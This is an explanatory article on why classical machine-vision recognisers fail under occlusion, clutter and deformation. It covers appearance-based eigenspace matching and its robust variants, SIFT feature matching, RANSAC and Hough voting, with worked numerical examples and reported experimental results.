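# Occlusion, clutter and deformation in machine vision: why classical recognisers failed, and what that means for robots and vehicles

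## What occlusion, clutter and deformation do to a recogniser

Object recognition is the branch of machine vision that identifies the objects in a picture and, usually, locates them. The target may be one particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower or a neighbour's car, or any member of a category, such as cars in general. Grauman and Leibe's textbook *Visual Object Recognition* (2011) treats these as two problems with different standard methods. The output can be a single label for the whole image, but a robot arm or a car needs at least a box around each object. A more detailed output is a map that assigns every pixel to an object or to the background.

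By the 1960s, programs could recognise simple shapes in clean pictures, but they failed on ordinary ones. A photograph of a cat can illustrate why.

### The difficulties

Suppose the photograph shows a grey cat on a living-room rug, and a program has to find it.

**Occlusion** occurs when something else hides part or all of an object from the sensor, as when a cushion and a chair leg stand between the camera and a cat. It is partial if the cat's head and back still show, and full if the cat has gone under the sofa, in which case no program can find it from the pixels of that one picture. **Truncation** occurs when part of the object lies outside the frame, such as the cat's back half in a badly aimed photo. It also removes evidence, but without putting another object in front of the cat. **Clutter** is everything else in the picture that a program can mistake for the cat or mix into its description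 of the cat, such as a grey slipper or the stripes of a cushion just behind its ears. **Deformation** is a change in the object's shape or in the arrangement of its parts, as when the cat curls up to sleep and its tail lies next to its nose.

PASCAL VOC, an annual competition that began in 2005 and became the standard test for object detectors, used the single label "truncated" for two of these cases. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that annotators applied it whenever the box in the image did not match the object's full extent, whether the object ran off the picture or was partly hidden behind a wall. The competition added a separate "occluded" label only in 2008.

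The threshold for heavy occlusion is also a convention. For *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues filmed about ten hours of Los Angeles traffic from a moving car. Their annotators drew two boxes for each partly hidden pedestrian, one around the whole body, guessing at the hidden parts, and one around the visible part. The occluded share is the fraction of the whole-body box that lies outside the visible box. They called occlusion up to 35% partial and from 35% to 80% heavy, and usually treated anything above 80% as full. About 70% of the pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame, and 19% in every frame. Feet were hidden far more often than heads, presumably because most obstacles stand on the ground.

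Many data sets record occlusion less precisely. According to *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025), annotators of cyclist images typically choose by eye between a few labels such as "low", "partial" and "heavy". To show what is at stake, the paper gives the example of a cyclist who crosses the road from behind a stationary truck.

### Where each difficulty enters

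Classical recognisers differ in detail, but nearly all follow the same steps. They describe a region of the image by a list of numbers, such as the raw brightness of the pixels or a summary of the edges. They compare that list with a stored model to get a score, and report a detection if the score falls on the right side of a threshold.

Occlusion can make a simple recogniser choose the wrong object. Suppose a program compares a region of 100 pixels, each with a grey level from 0 (black) to 255 (white), with a stored view by squaring the difference at each pixel and adding up the results. A lower total means a better match. An unobstructed cat that exactly matches its stored view gets a total of 0. If a chair leg covers 20 of the pixels and makes each one 100 levels darker, the total rises to 20 × 100² = 200,000. Suppose the program also has a stored view of a rabbit that is 30 levels darker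 than the cat at every pixel. Compared with the rabbit, the 80 visible cat pixels contribute 80 × 30² = 72,000 and the 20 chair-leg pixels contribute 20 × 70² = 98,000, for a total of 170,000. The program therefore chooses the rabbit, even though 80 of the 100 pixels match the cat exactly.

If the program had known which 20 pixels to skip, the cat would have scored 0 and the rabbit 72,000, so all the harm in this case came from the foreign evidence and none from the missing evidence.

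This split between lost and foreign evidence still appears in current neural networks. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained a network to distinguish 196 types of car, then covered increasing portions of the test photographs with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble. At the same coverage, the textured occluders reduced accuracy more than the grey ones, and foliage and rubble reduced it more than smoke. Maps of the pixels that drove the network's output showed why. Under grey patches, these pixels stayed on the visible parts of the car, while under foliage and rubble they often shifted onto the occluder. The researchers then painted suspected occluders grey and switched to a version of the network trained at a similar level of occlusion. This raised the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion by 18.5 points over standard training on occluded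 images.

Grey paint cannot restore what the occluder hid, though. Objects carry redundant information, so a recogniser can tolerate some occlusion before its accuracy falls sharply. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested a model that estimates which way an object faces, counting an answer as right if it fell within 30 degrees. The test covered part of the object's bounding box with a single black rectangle, enlarged in steps. Accuracy fell from 79.8% with nothing covered to 74.8% at 40% coverage, 70.8% at 50%, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%.

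However, the same model scored 63.0% on photographs in the 60–80% occlusion band of a separate benchmark, much higher than expected from the black-rectangle test. The most likely explanation is that the two tests cover different parts of the object and calculate the covered share differently. A figure such as "70% occluded" is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

Clutter forces a detector to use a strict threshold for accepting a region as the target. Everingham and colleagues note that a detector scanning an image meets many thousands of regions without the target for every region with it. If it examines 100,000 regions and errs on only one in 10,000, it still raises ten false alarms per picture. Clutter also affects the description of the target, because a rectangular box around a cat always includes some background, such as the rug.

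The obvious way to tolerate occlusion is to accept a looser match, but this also produces false matches in clutter. In *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, Mundy recalls an aircraft detector he built with Dan Thompson in the 1980s. The program matched pairs of corners in an aerial photograph to a 3-D model and kept the hypotheses on which many pairs agreed. It found aircraft at airfields with 99% accuracy, helped by bland backgrounds and little occlusion. When Mundy and Thompson loosened the required agreement, the program reported aircraft all over the same scene, and the edges of a bright strip of pavement matched a wing well. Mundy calls this hallucination. A program that requires eight matching features out of ten will miss a half-hidden aircraft, while one that requires only four will find it but also mistake some of the pavement for aircraft.

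Deformation moves the evidence to places the model does not cover. A template of a standing cat has a region for the tail, and when the cat curls up, that region contains rug. The score falls both because the tail is missing and because the rug is in its place. Walking people cause a mild form of the same problem. Dollár and colleagues found that a pedestrian's height in the image changes gradually from frame to frame, while the width swings with the arms and legs. A designer can allow the parts to move, but each extra arrangement the model permits is one more that clutter can resemble.

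### From geometric models to learned appearance

For decades most researchers wanted the stored model to be geometric. Given an object's 3-D shape, one can calculate its outline from any viewpoint, and outlines vary little with lighting. In the 1960s, L. G. Roberts's program recovered the 3-D layout of block-like solids from a single photograph. Blocks in this "blocks world" could hide one another, but Mundy lists occlusion by unknown shapes, foliage and complex backgrounds among the things it left out.

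In the 1970s, researchers modelled objects as generic volumes, such as cylinders with a bent axis and a varying cross-section. These volumes were hard to extract from real images. Dickinson's *The Evolution of Object Categorization and the Challenge of Image Abstraction* describes how researchers simplified the scenes by removing surface markings from the objects, controlling the lighting and reducing the clutter, instead of making the models work on real images. In the 1980s they switched to exact 3-D models of individual objects, whose geometry let recognisers cope with occlusion. David Lowe's SCERPO system picked out plastic razors that largely hid one another, and recognising heavily occluded objects became something of an academic contest.

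Geometric methods also required someone to build a detailed model of every object, and they depended on finding edges that might not appear in the image. The edge between two faces of a matt block, for example, vanishes when light falls equally on both. Texture caused the opposite problem by producing hundreds of edges, which increased the number of possible matches to check.

In the early 1990s, learning from images displaced these earlier methods. Dickinson attributes the change to faster computers and to using a turntable and a camera in place of the modelling work. Comparing pixels directly also let programs skip segmentation, the error-prone step of separating an object from its surroundings.

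In 1996 researchers compared SLAM, an appearance-based recogniser, with MORSE, a geometric one, on rotationally symmetric objects under varying occlusion. Neither system was clearly better, which Mundy, from the geometric side, found very surprising. Both handled limited occlusion and did badly when it was heavy. SLAM's advantage over MORSE was that it could learn any object automatically.

Three families of learned recogniser matter most for what followed. **Appearance-based recognisers**, mainly of the 1990s, compare the pixels of a whole image region with stored views. Examples are Turk and Pentland's face recogniser of 1991 and Murase and Nayar's object recogniser of 1995. **Sliding-window detectors** apply a classifier to a box of fixed shape at every position and scale in the image. The best known is Dalal and Triggs's person detector of 2005. **Parts-based recognisers** find parts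 of an object and score their arrangement. The idea dates from the 1970s and returned in learned form in the 2000s, notably in the deformable part model of 2010. The families overlap. Fidler, in the lecture slides *Object Detection*, classes the deformable part model as a sliding-window method because it also scans the image. Matching of small local patches, which Schmid and Mohr introduced in 1997 and Lowe developed in 1999, is closest to the parts-based family.

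### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose 40 photographs contain 10 cats. A detector returns 12 boxes, 8 on cats and 4 on slippers and cushions. **Recall** is the share of real objects it found, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. **Precision** is the share of its detections that are correct, 8 out of 12, or about 0.67.

People who work on vehicles usually report the same counts as a **miss rate** and a number of **false positives per image**. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector failed to find, here 2 out of 10, or 0.2. The 4 false positives in 40 images give 0.1 per image. Dollár and colleagues prefer this pair because a car can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms per image, regardless of how many pedestrians are present.

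All four numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it lets in more detections, both right and wrong, so researchers vary it and summarise the resulting curve. **Average precision** (AP) does this on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the 2007 PASCAL rules, AP is the average of the best precision the detector achieves at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1). If two of the ten cats are so well hidden that no threshold recovers them, the last two levels count as zero and AP cannot exceed 9/11, about 0.82. The equivalent for pedestrian detection, the log-average miss rate, averages the miss rate at nine points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image.

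A score also depends on what counts as finding an object. The usual rule divides the area that the detected box and the true box share by the area they cover together, and requires more than 0.5. For a half-hidden person, the result depends on how the true box is drawn. Dollár and colleagues draw it around the full body, including hidden parts, so a box drawn tightly around the visible upper half covers at most half of it and fails. The PASCAL boxes enclose only what is visible. PASCAL also drops objects marked "difficult" from the score, and the level of occlusion was one reason for the mark, so its published AP figures leave out some of the worst cases.

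The **breakdown point**, a term from statistics, describes the calculation inside a recogniser. It is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simple version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. The values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 have a mean of 6 and a median of 5. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises the mean to 204 but leaves the median at 5. A single bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far however large the sample, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting three of the five values, or about half of a large sample. No estimate of a typical value that shifts along with the data has a higher breakdown point than the median.

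The sum of squared differences in the cat example behaves like the mean, since every pixel contributes and only the camera's range limits how much a bad one can add. Grey levels stop at 255, so a chair leg cannot make the total infinite, but 20 bad pixels in 100 were enough to raise the cat's total above the rabbit's.

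## Whole-image matching: the Murase-Nayar eigenspace on occluded objects

The cat example compared a region of the image with one stored view, pixel by pixel. A program that has to recognise an object from any side needs thousands of stored views, and comparing the region with all of them is slow. *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance* (Murase and Nayar, 1995) presents a faster method that gives nearly the same answer from 20 or fewer numbers per view. SLAM, the system that researchers compared with MORSE in 1996, is a software library for this method. The method's arithmetic is simple enough to trace exactly how a hidden pixel leads to a wrong answer.

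### From turntable pictures to a curve of poses

Murase and Nayar put each object on a motorised turntable and photographed it every 4 degrees, which gave 90 views. A robot arm moved a lamp to five positions, and they took all 90 views at each one, for a total of 450 pictures per object.

A program then separated the object in each picture from the dark background with a brightness threshold, set the background to zero (black), and resized the object so that its longer side fitted a frame of 128 by 128 pixels. To remove the effect of a brighter or dimmer lamp, it divided every pixel by the square root of the sum of the picture's squared pixel values. Each picture was then a list of 16,384 numbers.

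Neighbouring views look alike, so these lists contain much repetition. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, compresses them. It subtracts the average picture from every view and finds the pattern of pixel values along which the views differ most. Each further pattern is at right angles to the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. These patterns are each as large as a picture and are called **eigenimages**. Adding the right amounts of the first few eigenimages to the average picture closely approximates any of the original views. Those first few eigenimages form the eigenspace, and 20 or fewer were enough for the objects Murase and Nayar used.

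The "right amounts" are the **coefficients**. To find one, the program multiplies each pixel of the picture (after subtracting the average) by the corresponding pixel of the eigenimage, and adds up the products. If *x*ⱼ is the value of pixel *j* in the picture and *e*ⱼ its value in the eigenimage, the coefficient is

*a* = *x*₁*e*₁ + *x*₂*e*₂ + … + *x*ₘ*e*ₘ

where *m* is the number of pixels. Mathematicians call this step **projection**.

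With 20 eigenimages, each view becomes 20 coefficients, the coordinates of a point in a 20-dimensional space. As the turntable rotates, the point moves gradually, returning to its starting position after a full turn. Murase and Nayar drew a smooth curve through the points so that the model also covers poses between the photographs. If the lamp also moves, the curve becomes a surface. This curve or surface is the object's **parametric eigenspace** representation.

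To recognise an object in a new picture, the program cuts the object out, standardises it, projects it into the eigenspace and finds the nearest curve. That curve identifies the object, and the nearest point on it gives the pose. Murase and Nayar used one eigenspace built from all the objects to find the identity, then a separate one for each object to find the pose. The squared distance between two points in the eigenspace is approximately the sum of squared differences between the two pictures, so the program picks the most similar view by the same measure as in the cat example, but much faster.

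This worked very well on clean views. Murase and Nayar tested two sets of four objects, using 1,080 new pictures per set at poses between those used for learning. Recognition for the first set was poor with fewer than four eigenimages and nearly perfect with ten. The average pose error in both sets was 0.5 degrees after learning from 90 poses, and 1.0 to 1.2 degrees after learning from only 18. They also built a 20-object system that identified all 320 test pictures correctly, with an average pose error of 1.59 degrees, and took less than a second for each on a workstation of the time.

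All of these figures come from whole objects that a program could separate from the background. Murase and Nayar list both conditions as limitations, and write that the technique "simply cannot handle substantial degrees of occlusions". The 20-object system received images of one object at a time against a dark backdrop. Murase and Nayar could isolate a moving car by subtracting a picture of the empty scene, but they had no general way to isolate a still object in an ordinary room.

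### How hidden pixels corrupt the visible ones

Each coefficient is a sum of products, one for every pixel in the frame, including pixels that don't show the object. A four-pixel picture is enough to show the effect. To keep the numbers small, we leave out the average picture and use a single eigenimage, (½, ½, ½, ½).

The picture (2, 2, 2, 2) has the coefficient 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and multiplying the eigenimage by 4 gives back the picture exactly. If a black object covers the last two pixels, the picture becomes (2, 2, 0, 0), the coefficient falls to 2, and the rebuilt picture is (1, 1, 1, 1). The first two pixels are still visible, but the model rebuilds them at half their real brightness. If the covering object is bright, with value 10, the picture is (2, 2, 10, 10), the coefficient is 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 12, and the rebuilt picture is (6, 6, 6, 6), three times the original brightness at every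 pixel.

Leonardis and Bischof (2000) show in *Robust Recognition Using Eigenimages* that, in general, the error in each coefficient is the sum, over the hidden pixels, of the difference between the true value and the occluder's value, multiplied by the eigenimage's value at that pixel. Eigenimages usually have non-zero values all over the object, so an occluder shifts every coefficient. Each coefficient scales a whole eigenimage, so the error also reaches the visible part. In the eigenspace, the picture's point moves off its own curve and may end up nearer to the wrong pose or to another object's curve.

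If one of the four pixels in the same sum changes to *v*, the coefficient becomes 3 + *v*/2, which grows without limit as *v* grows. One bad pixel can make the coefficient arbitrarily large in a picture of any size, so the breakdown point is 0%, the same as for the mean. Even with *v* at 255, the camera's upper limit, the coefficient would be 130.5 instead of 4.

Standardising the picture does further damage before the projection. The picture (2, 2, 2, 2) has a magnitude of 4, so each pixel becomes 0.5. With the bright occluder, the magnitude is √208, or about 14.4, and the two visible pixels each become 0.14. Resizing has a similar weakness. If a box hides one end of a long object, the program finds a shorter object and may enlarge it to fill the frame. It then compares most of the visible pixels with the wrong part of the stored view.

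A new background has much the same effect as an occluder. The stored views have black surroundings, so a patterned tablecloth adds products to the sum that were not there during learning. The calculation is the same whether the cloth lies beside the object or in front of it. Pixels that were black in every stored view have no effect, because every eigenimage is zero there and so are the products. The background causes errors at pixels that the object covers in some poses but not others, such as the area that a mug's handle sweeps through as the mug turns.

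Murase and Nayar proposed using only the pixels that the object covers in every stored view. This removes the background but also discards the handle, and it doesn't help when something blocks the remaining pixels. A later version by Edwards and Murase adapted this pixel mask to the occluder, but assumed the occluder was another of the stored objects.

### Estimating the coefficients from a sample of pixels

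In the four-pixel example, a program that knew which pixels were hidden could ignore them. Either visible pixel gives the equation 2 = *a* × ½, so *a* = 4, the correct coefficient. Everson and Sirovich (1994), in *The Karhunen-Loève Procedure for Gappy Data*, showed that the same approach works for real data with known gaps, by finding the coefficients that best fit the remaining values. In principle, 15 good pixels are enough to find 15 coefficients, and a picture has thousands of pixels, but it is hard to tell which ones are good.

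Leonardis and Bischof solved this by trial and error, an idea they had first published in *Dealing with Occlusions in the Eigenspace Approach* (1996). Their program picks 180 pixels at random, 12 for each of 15 coefficients, and finds the coefficients that fit them with the smallest sum of squared errors. Some of these pixels usually lie on the occluder and distort the fit, but they also tend to fit worst. The program therefore drops the worst quarter, fits again, and repeats until the remaining pixels fit within a tolerance or too few are left. It then moves the result to the nearest point on the curve of poses, since points off the curve do not correspond to real views of the object. Finally, it rebuilds the whole picture and marks the pixels where the rebuilt and actual values agree. The result is a hypothesis that a certain object in a certain pose accounts for those pixels.

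A random sample can contain so many occluder pixels that the program discards good pixels and keeps bad ones. On one occluded test picture, four of eight samples led to roughly the right answer. The program therefore draws several samples for each object, and the number it needs rises steeply once the share of bad pixels exceeds what a single fit can tolerate.

To choose among the hypotheses, the program gives each one a point for every pixel it explains, then subtracts a penalty for the remaining error and a fixed amount for every coefficient. With the settings Leonardis and Bischof used, the fixed amounts total 50 × 15 = 750, so a hypothesis has to explain more than 750 pixels to be kept. Two hypotheses that explain the same pixels split the points for them, and both are kept only if each also explains enough pixels that the other does not. This let the program recover two objects, one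 partly in front of the other, without knowing in advance how many there were. The scoring rule comes from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down.

### What happened on COIL-20

COIL-20 is a Columbia University set of 1,440 pictures showing 20 objects, each from 72 directions 5 degrees apart. Leonardis and Bischof built the eigenspaces from every second view and tested on the views in between. In the first experiment they covered 10% to 60% of each test picture and used both methods to estimate the object's orientation. The table gives the median error in degrees over several objects.

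| Share occluded | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard projection | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Robust method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

Orientation error can range from 0 to 180 degrees, so random guessing would give a median error of about 90 degrees. The standard method was still nearly right at 30% occlusion, but at 40% it was no better than guessing.

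The coefficients degraded more gradually and were already quite wrong at 10% occlusion. But the stored views lie far apart in a 15-dimensional space, so a point can move a long way before another view becomes its nearest neighbour. Once that happens, the answer can jump to an unrelated pose. A correct answer at 20% occlusion therefore gives little indication of how close the system is to failing.

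Tests with scattered noise make the standard method look better than it is. When Leonardis and Bischof turned random pixels black or white, its median error was only 10 degrees with 80% of the pixels corrupted. Scattered black and white pixels shift the coefficients in different directions, so their effects probably largely cancel, whereas a solid patch tends to shift the coefficients in one direction.

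The second experiment tested whether the methods could identify which of the 20 objects was in the picture. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. With half the picture covered, the standard method was right 12% of the time and the robust method 66%. Among the correctly recognised objects, the median orientation error was 50 degrees for the standard method and 5 degrees for the robust one. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, because the patch completely hid certain objects in some poses.

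The gap between 12% and 66% may overstate the benefit of robust fitting, because the standard method had to represent all 20 objects with 15 shared eigenimages, while the robust method had 15 for each object. Murase and Nayar's own 20-object system used 20 eigenimages. The orientation test is the cleaner comparison because both methods used the eigenspace of a single object.

### The cost of the robust method

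To find objects in a cluttered scene, the program has to repeat the procedure all over the image. Leonardis and Bischof ran it on a 540 by 256 pixel picture, starting ten hypotheses per object at every second pixel. It found all the objects correctly, but the unoptimised program took about 3.8 hours on a 450 MHz Pentium II. A hierarchical version took about 10 minutes. Bischof and Leonardis (1998), in *Robust recognition of scaled eigenimages through a hierarchical approach*, explain that a blurred and shrunken picture gives the same coefficients as the full one, so the program can make its first estimates on a small picture and carry them over to the larger ones.

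Running time matters less now that computers are much faster. Sensitivity to scale is a more basic problem. The fit assumes that each pixel in the picture shows the same part of the object as the corresponding pixel in the eigenimages. If the object appears a fifth larger than expected, many visible pixels no longer match, and the program may discard them along with the occluder's pixels. Bischof and Leonardis used the hierarchical version to extend the method to objects of different sizes, but the method must then estimate the scale as well.

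Dhua, Cutzu and colleagues doubted that random sampling was reliable. In *Translation, Scale and Occlusion-Tolerant Recognition with Multiple Eigenspace Models*, they replaced it with a mask that marks which pixels show the background and which show something in front of it. The program guesses the mask, estimates the background from the unmasked pixels, and uses the result to improve the mask. In tests with three soft toys in two offices, it recognised the toy in 11 of 12 pictures that contained one toy, and 12 of the 16 toys in pictures where two overlapped. In one failure, the toy lion's mask also covered the toy giraffe's neck and head, leaving too few pixels to detect the giraffe. The method also needs an eigenspace of the empty room, which a robot or a car in a new place would not have.

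All these repairs need an eigenspace that can rebuild a picture, because the program uses the rebuilt picture to spot the pixels that do not belong. Some related methods keep only the directions that best separate one class from another. They often classify clean pictures more accurately, but they retain too little information to rebuild the picture. Fidler, Skočaj and Leonardis, in *Combining Reconstructive and Discriminative Subspace Methods for Robust Classification and Regression*, point out that the breakdown point of these methods is also zero. They combined the separating directions with a few eigenimages and tested the result on faces of 40 people. Accuracy dropped only when more than about half of the face was covered.

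### Robust error measures, modular eigenspaces and eigenwindows

Another way to limit the damage is to cap how much a bad pixel can count. Black and Jepson (1998), in *EigenTracking*, replaced the squared error *x*² with *x*²/(σ² + *x*²), where σ is a setting they gradually lowered during the fit. With σ at 10, an error of 10 counts as 0.5 and an error of 100 as 0.99, and no error can count for more than 1.

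They demonstrated the difference on a picture whose lower two-thirds came from a Coke can and whose upper third came from a 7UP can. Ordinary projection produced a faint, blurred Coke can with traces of the "7UP" lettering. The new measure recovered the Coke can much more accurately, and a second fit to the rejected pixels recovered the 7UP can.

These results are better than statistical theory would suggest. The breakdown point for this kind of estimate is below 1/(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of quantities to estimate. Black and Jepson estimated up to 56, which puts the breakdown point below 2%, but in practice their fits tolerated roughly 35% to 45% bad pixels. They suspect that the large number of pixels explains the discrepancy, and say that it needs further study. The more practical limitation is that the fit only refines a rough initial guess of where the object is. That suits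 tracking, where the previous video frame supplies the guess, but it does not find an object in a new picture.

Dividing the object into pieces lets an occluder spoil only the pieces it touches. Pentland, Moghaddam and Starner (1994), in *View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces for Face Recognition*, built separate eigenspaces for the eyes, nose and mouth. They tested recognition on 45 people, learning from neutral faces and testing on smiling ones, and left out the mouth because smiling changes it most. The eyes and nose alone identified 95% of the people, as many as the whole face did, and combining them with the whole face raised this to 98%. They also tried three altered faces, with a hand near the face, face paint and a beard. Matching by eyes and nose identified all three correctly, while whole-face matching identified none. Three pictures are only an illustration, and a hand over the eyes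 would corrupt the eye coefficients just as it corrupts those of a whole face.

Ohba and Ikeuchi (1997), in *Detectability, uniqueness, and reliability of eigen windows for stable verification*, applied the same idea to bin picking, where a robot takes parts from a heap in which most of them partly cover one another. Their **eigenwindow** method stores many small patches of each object instead of whole views. If another part covers 6 of an object's 16 windows, the other 10 produce exactly the same coefficients as in a clean view. The patches take up a lot of memory, so Ohba and Ikeuchi scored them on detectability, uniqueness and reliability to decide which to keep. *Eigenfeatures for Planar Pose Measurement of Partially Occluded Objects* describes a similar system for assembly and inspection, which uses several small features on each object and matches them with a median, so that a few bad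 matches do not change the result much.

Each window still has its own small eigenspace with a breakdown point of 0%, so any window the occluder partly covers gives wrong coefficients. A small patch is also less distinctive than the whole object. A bright metal edge may match windows on several different parts in the bin. As Leonardis and Bischof note, the windows don't capture the object as a whole, and a further step is usually needed to work out which matches belong together.

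## Local feature matching: SIFT in cluttered scenes

Eigenwindows left two problems. The program had to search the whole image for every stored window, and then work out which matches belonged together. Lowe (1999), in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, solved both problems with the scale-invariant feature transform (**SIFT**). Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, refined the steps and measured how well most of them worked.

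### Keypoints and descriptors

A SIFT program starts by finding **keypoints**, small spots that it is likely to find again in another picture of the same object. It makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the picture and subtracts each copy from the next. The difference is largest where the picture contains a light or dark blob about as wide as the blur. A pixel in one of these difference images becomes a candidate if its value is higher, or lower, than all 26 of its neighbours, which are the eight around it, nine at the next finer level of blur and nine at the next coarser one. The program drops candidates with little contrast, and those on a straight edge, because a little noise can shift their position along the edge. In one small picture, this cut 832 candidates to 536. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels usually yields about 2,000 keypoints.

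SIFT records each keypoint's position and the level of blur at which it appeared, which gives the keypoint's size. If the object moves closer and doubles in size in the image, the same keypoints appear at twice the size. This removes the sensitivity to scale that limited robust eigenspace fitting. SIFT also assigns each keypoint the direction in which brightness changes most strongly around it and measures everything else relative to that direction, so rotating the image makes little difference.

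Next, the program describes the patch around the keypoint. It takes a grid of 16 by 16 samples, scaled and rotated to fit the keypoint, and finds the direction and strength of the brightness change at each sample. It then divides the grid into 16 squares and, within each square, adds up the strengths in each of eight directions. The resulting 128 numbers (16 × 8) are the **descriptor**. An edge can shift by up to four samples and still count towards the same square, so small distortions change the descriptor only slightly.

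The program also scales the 128 numbers to a fixed length to cancel changes in contrast. An occluder can affect only the descriptors of patches it overlaps, whereas in Murase and Nayar's method, which scales the whole picture at once, it can also change the values for parts it doesn't cover.

### The ratio test

To recognise objects, the program compares each descriptor in the new picture with descriptors from stored views and finds the closest one. Even a keypoint on the wallpaper has a closest descriptor, so the program must reject false matches. Setting a maximum distance works badly because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others. Lowe instead divides the distance to the closest descriptor by the distance to the closest one from a different object. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.60, the ratio is 0.5 and the match is probably right. If they are 0.50 and 0.55, the ratio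 is 0.91, and the keypoint resembles two different objects about equally well.

Lowe rejects a match if the distance from a keypoint's descriptor to the nearest stored descriptor is more than 0.8 times the distance to the second nearest. In a test with 40,000 stored keypoints, on pictures altered to imitate a 30-degree change of viewpoint, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones.

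A cluttered picture still leaves many false matches. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 keypoints in a picture have a correct match in the database, and the other 1,980 come from the background. At the rates Lowe measured, about 19 correct and 198 false matches pass the test, so only 9% of the remaining matches are correct. The share is often lower, because the test does not remove correct matches to other known objects in the scene. If the program is looking for a toy frog, a correct match to a toy train does not help. Lowe reports that the matches for one object often make up less than 1% of the total.

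### Why clutter is a search problem

The program now has to find the few matches that are consistent with each other. It describes the object's position by an **affine transformation**, which shifts, rotates, scales and stretches the stored view to fit the new picture. Six numbers define the transformation. Each match gives two equations, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, so three matches are enough to calculate them.

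A standard way to find three correct matches is **RANSAC** (random sample consensus). The program draws three matches at random, calculates the transformation, counts how many other matches agree with it, and repeats. If a share *w* of the matches is correct, the chance that all three are correct is about *w*³, and the chance that *N* draws all fail is (1 − *w*³)ᴺ. To be 99% sure of at least one good draw, the program needs

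*N* = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *w*³)

| Share of matches that are correct | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 20% | about 570 |
| 10% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | about 4.6 million |

A tenfold drop in the share of correct matches multiplies the work by about a thousand. The program must also check each draw against the other matches, and it may have to repeat the whole process for every object it can recognise. Lowe therefore ruled out RANSAC and similar methods for this step, noting that they perform poorly when the correct share falls much below 50%.

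Searching systematically instead of at random is also difficult in clutter. Grimson (1988), in *The Combinatorics of Object Recognition in Cluttered Environments Using Constrained Search*, analysed a program he had developed with Tomás Lozano-Pérez to find objects with straight edges. It takes the image edges one at a time and tries pairing each with every model edge. It abandons a line of search as soon as two pairings conflict, for example when two image edges meet at a different angle from the corresponding model edges. If every image edge belongs to the object, conflicts appear early and the expected work grows only with the square of the number of edges.

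In a cluttered scene the program must also be able to leave an edge out, because the edge may belong to something else. Leaving an edge out never causes a conflict, so if *c* of the image edges belong to the object, every subset of those *c* correct pairings is also free of conflict. There are 2ᶜ such subsets, so the work roughly doubles with each additional visible edge of the object.

Grimson's 1990 paper, *The Combinatorics of Heuristic Search Termination for Object Recognition in Cluttered Environments*, measured how many steps a program took to find an object among clutter. The model had 20 edges and the image had 35, of which 17 belonged to the object. The theory gives a lower bound of 20 × (35/17) × 2¹⁷, or about 5.4 million steps, and the program took about 10 million. Grimson then made it stop as soon as it had matched 30% of the model's edges. Over 100 random orderings of the image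 edges, the median fell to about 2,700 steps. The mean was higher, about 6,200, because the search took much longer when many clutter edges came first.

Stopping early solves the problem only when clutter is limited. Grimson estimated that the number of image edges has to stay below about 50*m*(*D*/*P*)², where *m* is the number of model edges, *D* the width of the image and *P* the length of the object's outline. For a 20-edge object, the limit is about 1,000 image edges if the outline is as long as the image is wide, and about 250 if it is twice as long. Beyond this limit, the program has to select edges that probably come from the same object before it starts matching.

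### Voting for a pose

The **Hough transform**, named after Paul Hough's patent of 1962, can make that selection. It works particularly well in SIFT because one match is enough to predict the whole pose. If a keypoint points up in the stored view but points right and is twice as large in the new picture, the object must have turned by 90 degrees and doubled in size. The keypoint's position then shows where the rest of the object should be.

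The program divides the possible poses into bins 30 degrees wide in rotation, a factor of two wide in scale, and a quarter of the object's size wide in horizontal and vertical position. Each match votes for the pose it implies, so correct matches collect in the same bins while false ones scatter. Because a pose near a bin boundary could fall on either side, each match votes for the two nearest bins in each of the four dimensions, or 2⁴ = 16 bins. With 2,000 matches the program casts only 32,000 votes, and it never has to try combinations of matches.

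False peaks appear when there are too many stray votes for the number of bins. Suppose the database contains 32 stored views, each with bins for 12 rotations, 4 scales and 64 positions, giving about 98,000 bins in total. The 198 false matches from the earlier example cast 3,168 votes. If these land at random, about one bin in every two pictures will collect three or more. If all 198 false matches point to the same stored view, which has only 3,072 bins, more than 250 bins will collect three or more votes by chance.

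The danger is greater for plain edges, because they have no descriptors to tell them apart. With 50 model edges and 100 image edges, the program must consider all 5,000 pairings, whereas SIFT would keep at most one match for each of 100 keypoints. Occlusion adds to the problem, because the visible piece of a partly hidden edge could come from anywhere along the model edge and so has to vote for many positions. Grimson and Huttenlocher concluded in *On the Sensitivity of the Hough Transform for Object Recognition* (1988) that the probability of false positives can be very high in complex scenes. Grimson's program therefore used the votes only to decide where to search first.

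### Checking the pose

SIFT also treats a peak as a hypothesis. For every bin with at least three votes, it finds the affine transformation that best fits the matches. It discards matches that disagree with this fit, using tolerances half as wide as the bins, and fits again. If fewer than three matches remain, it rejects the hypothesis. Otherwise it looks for other matches that fit the pose, since some may have landed in neighbouring bins.

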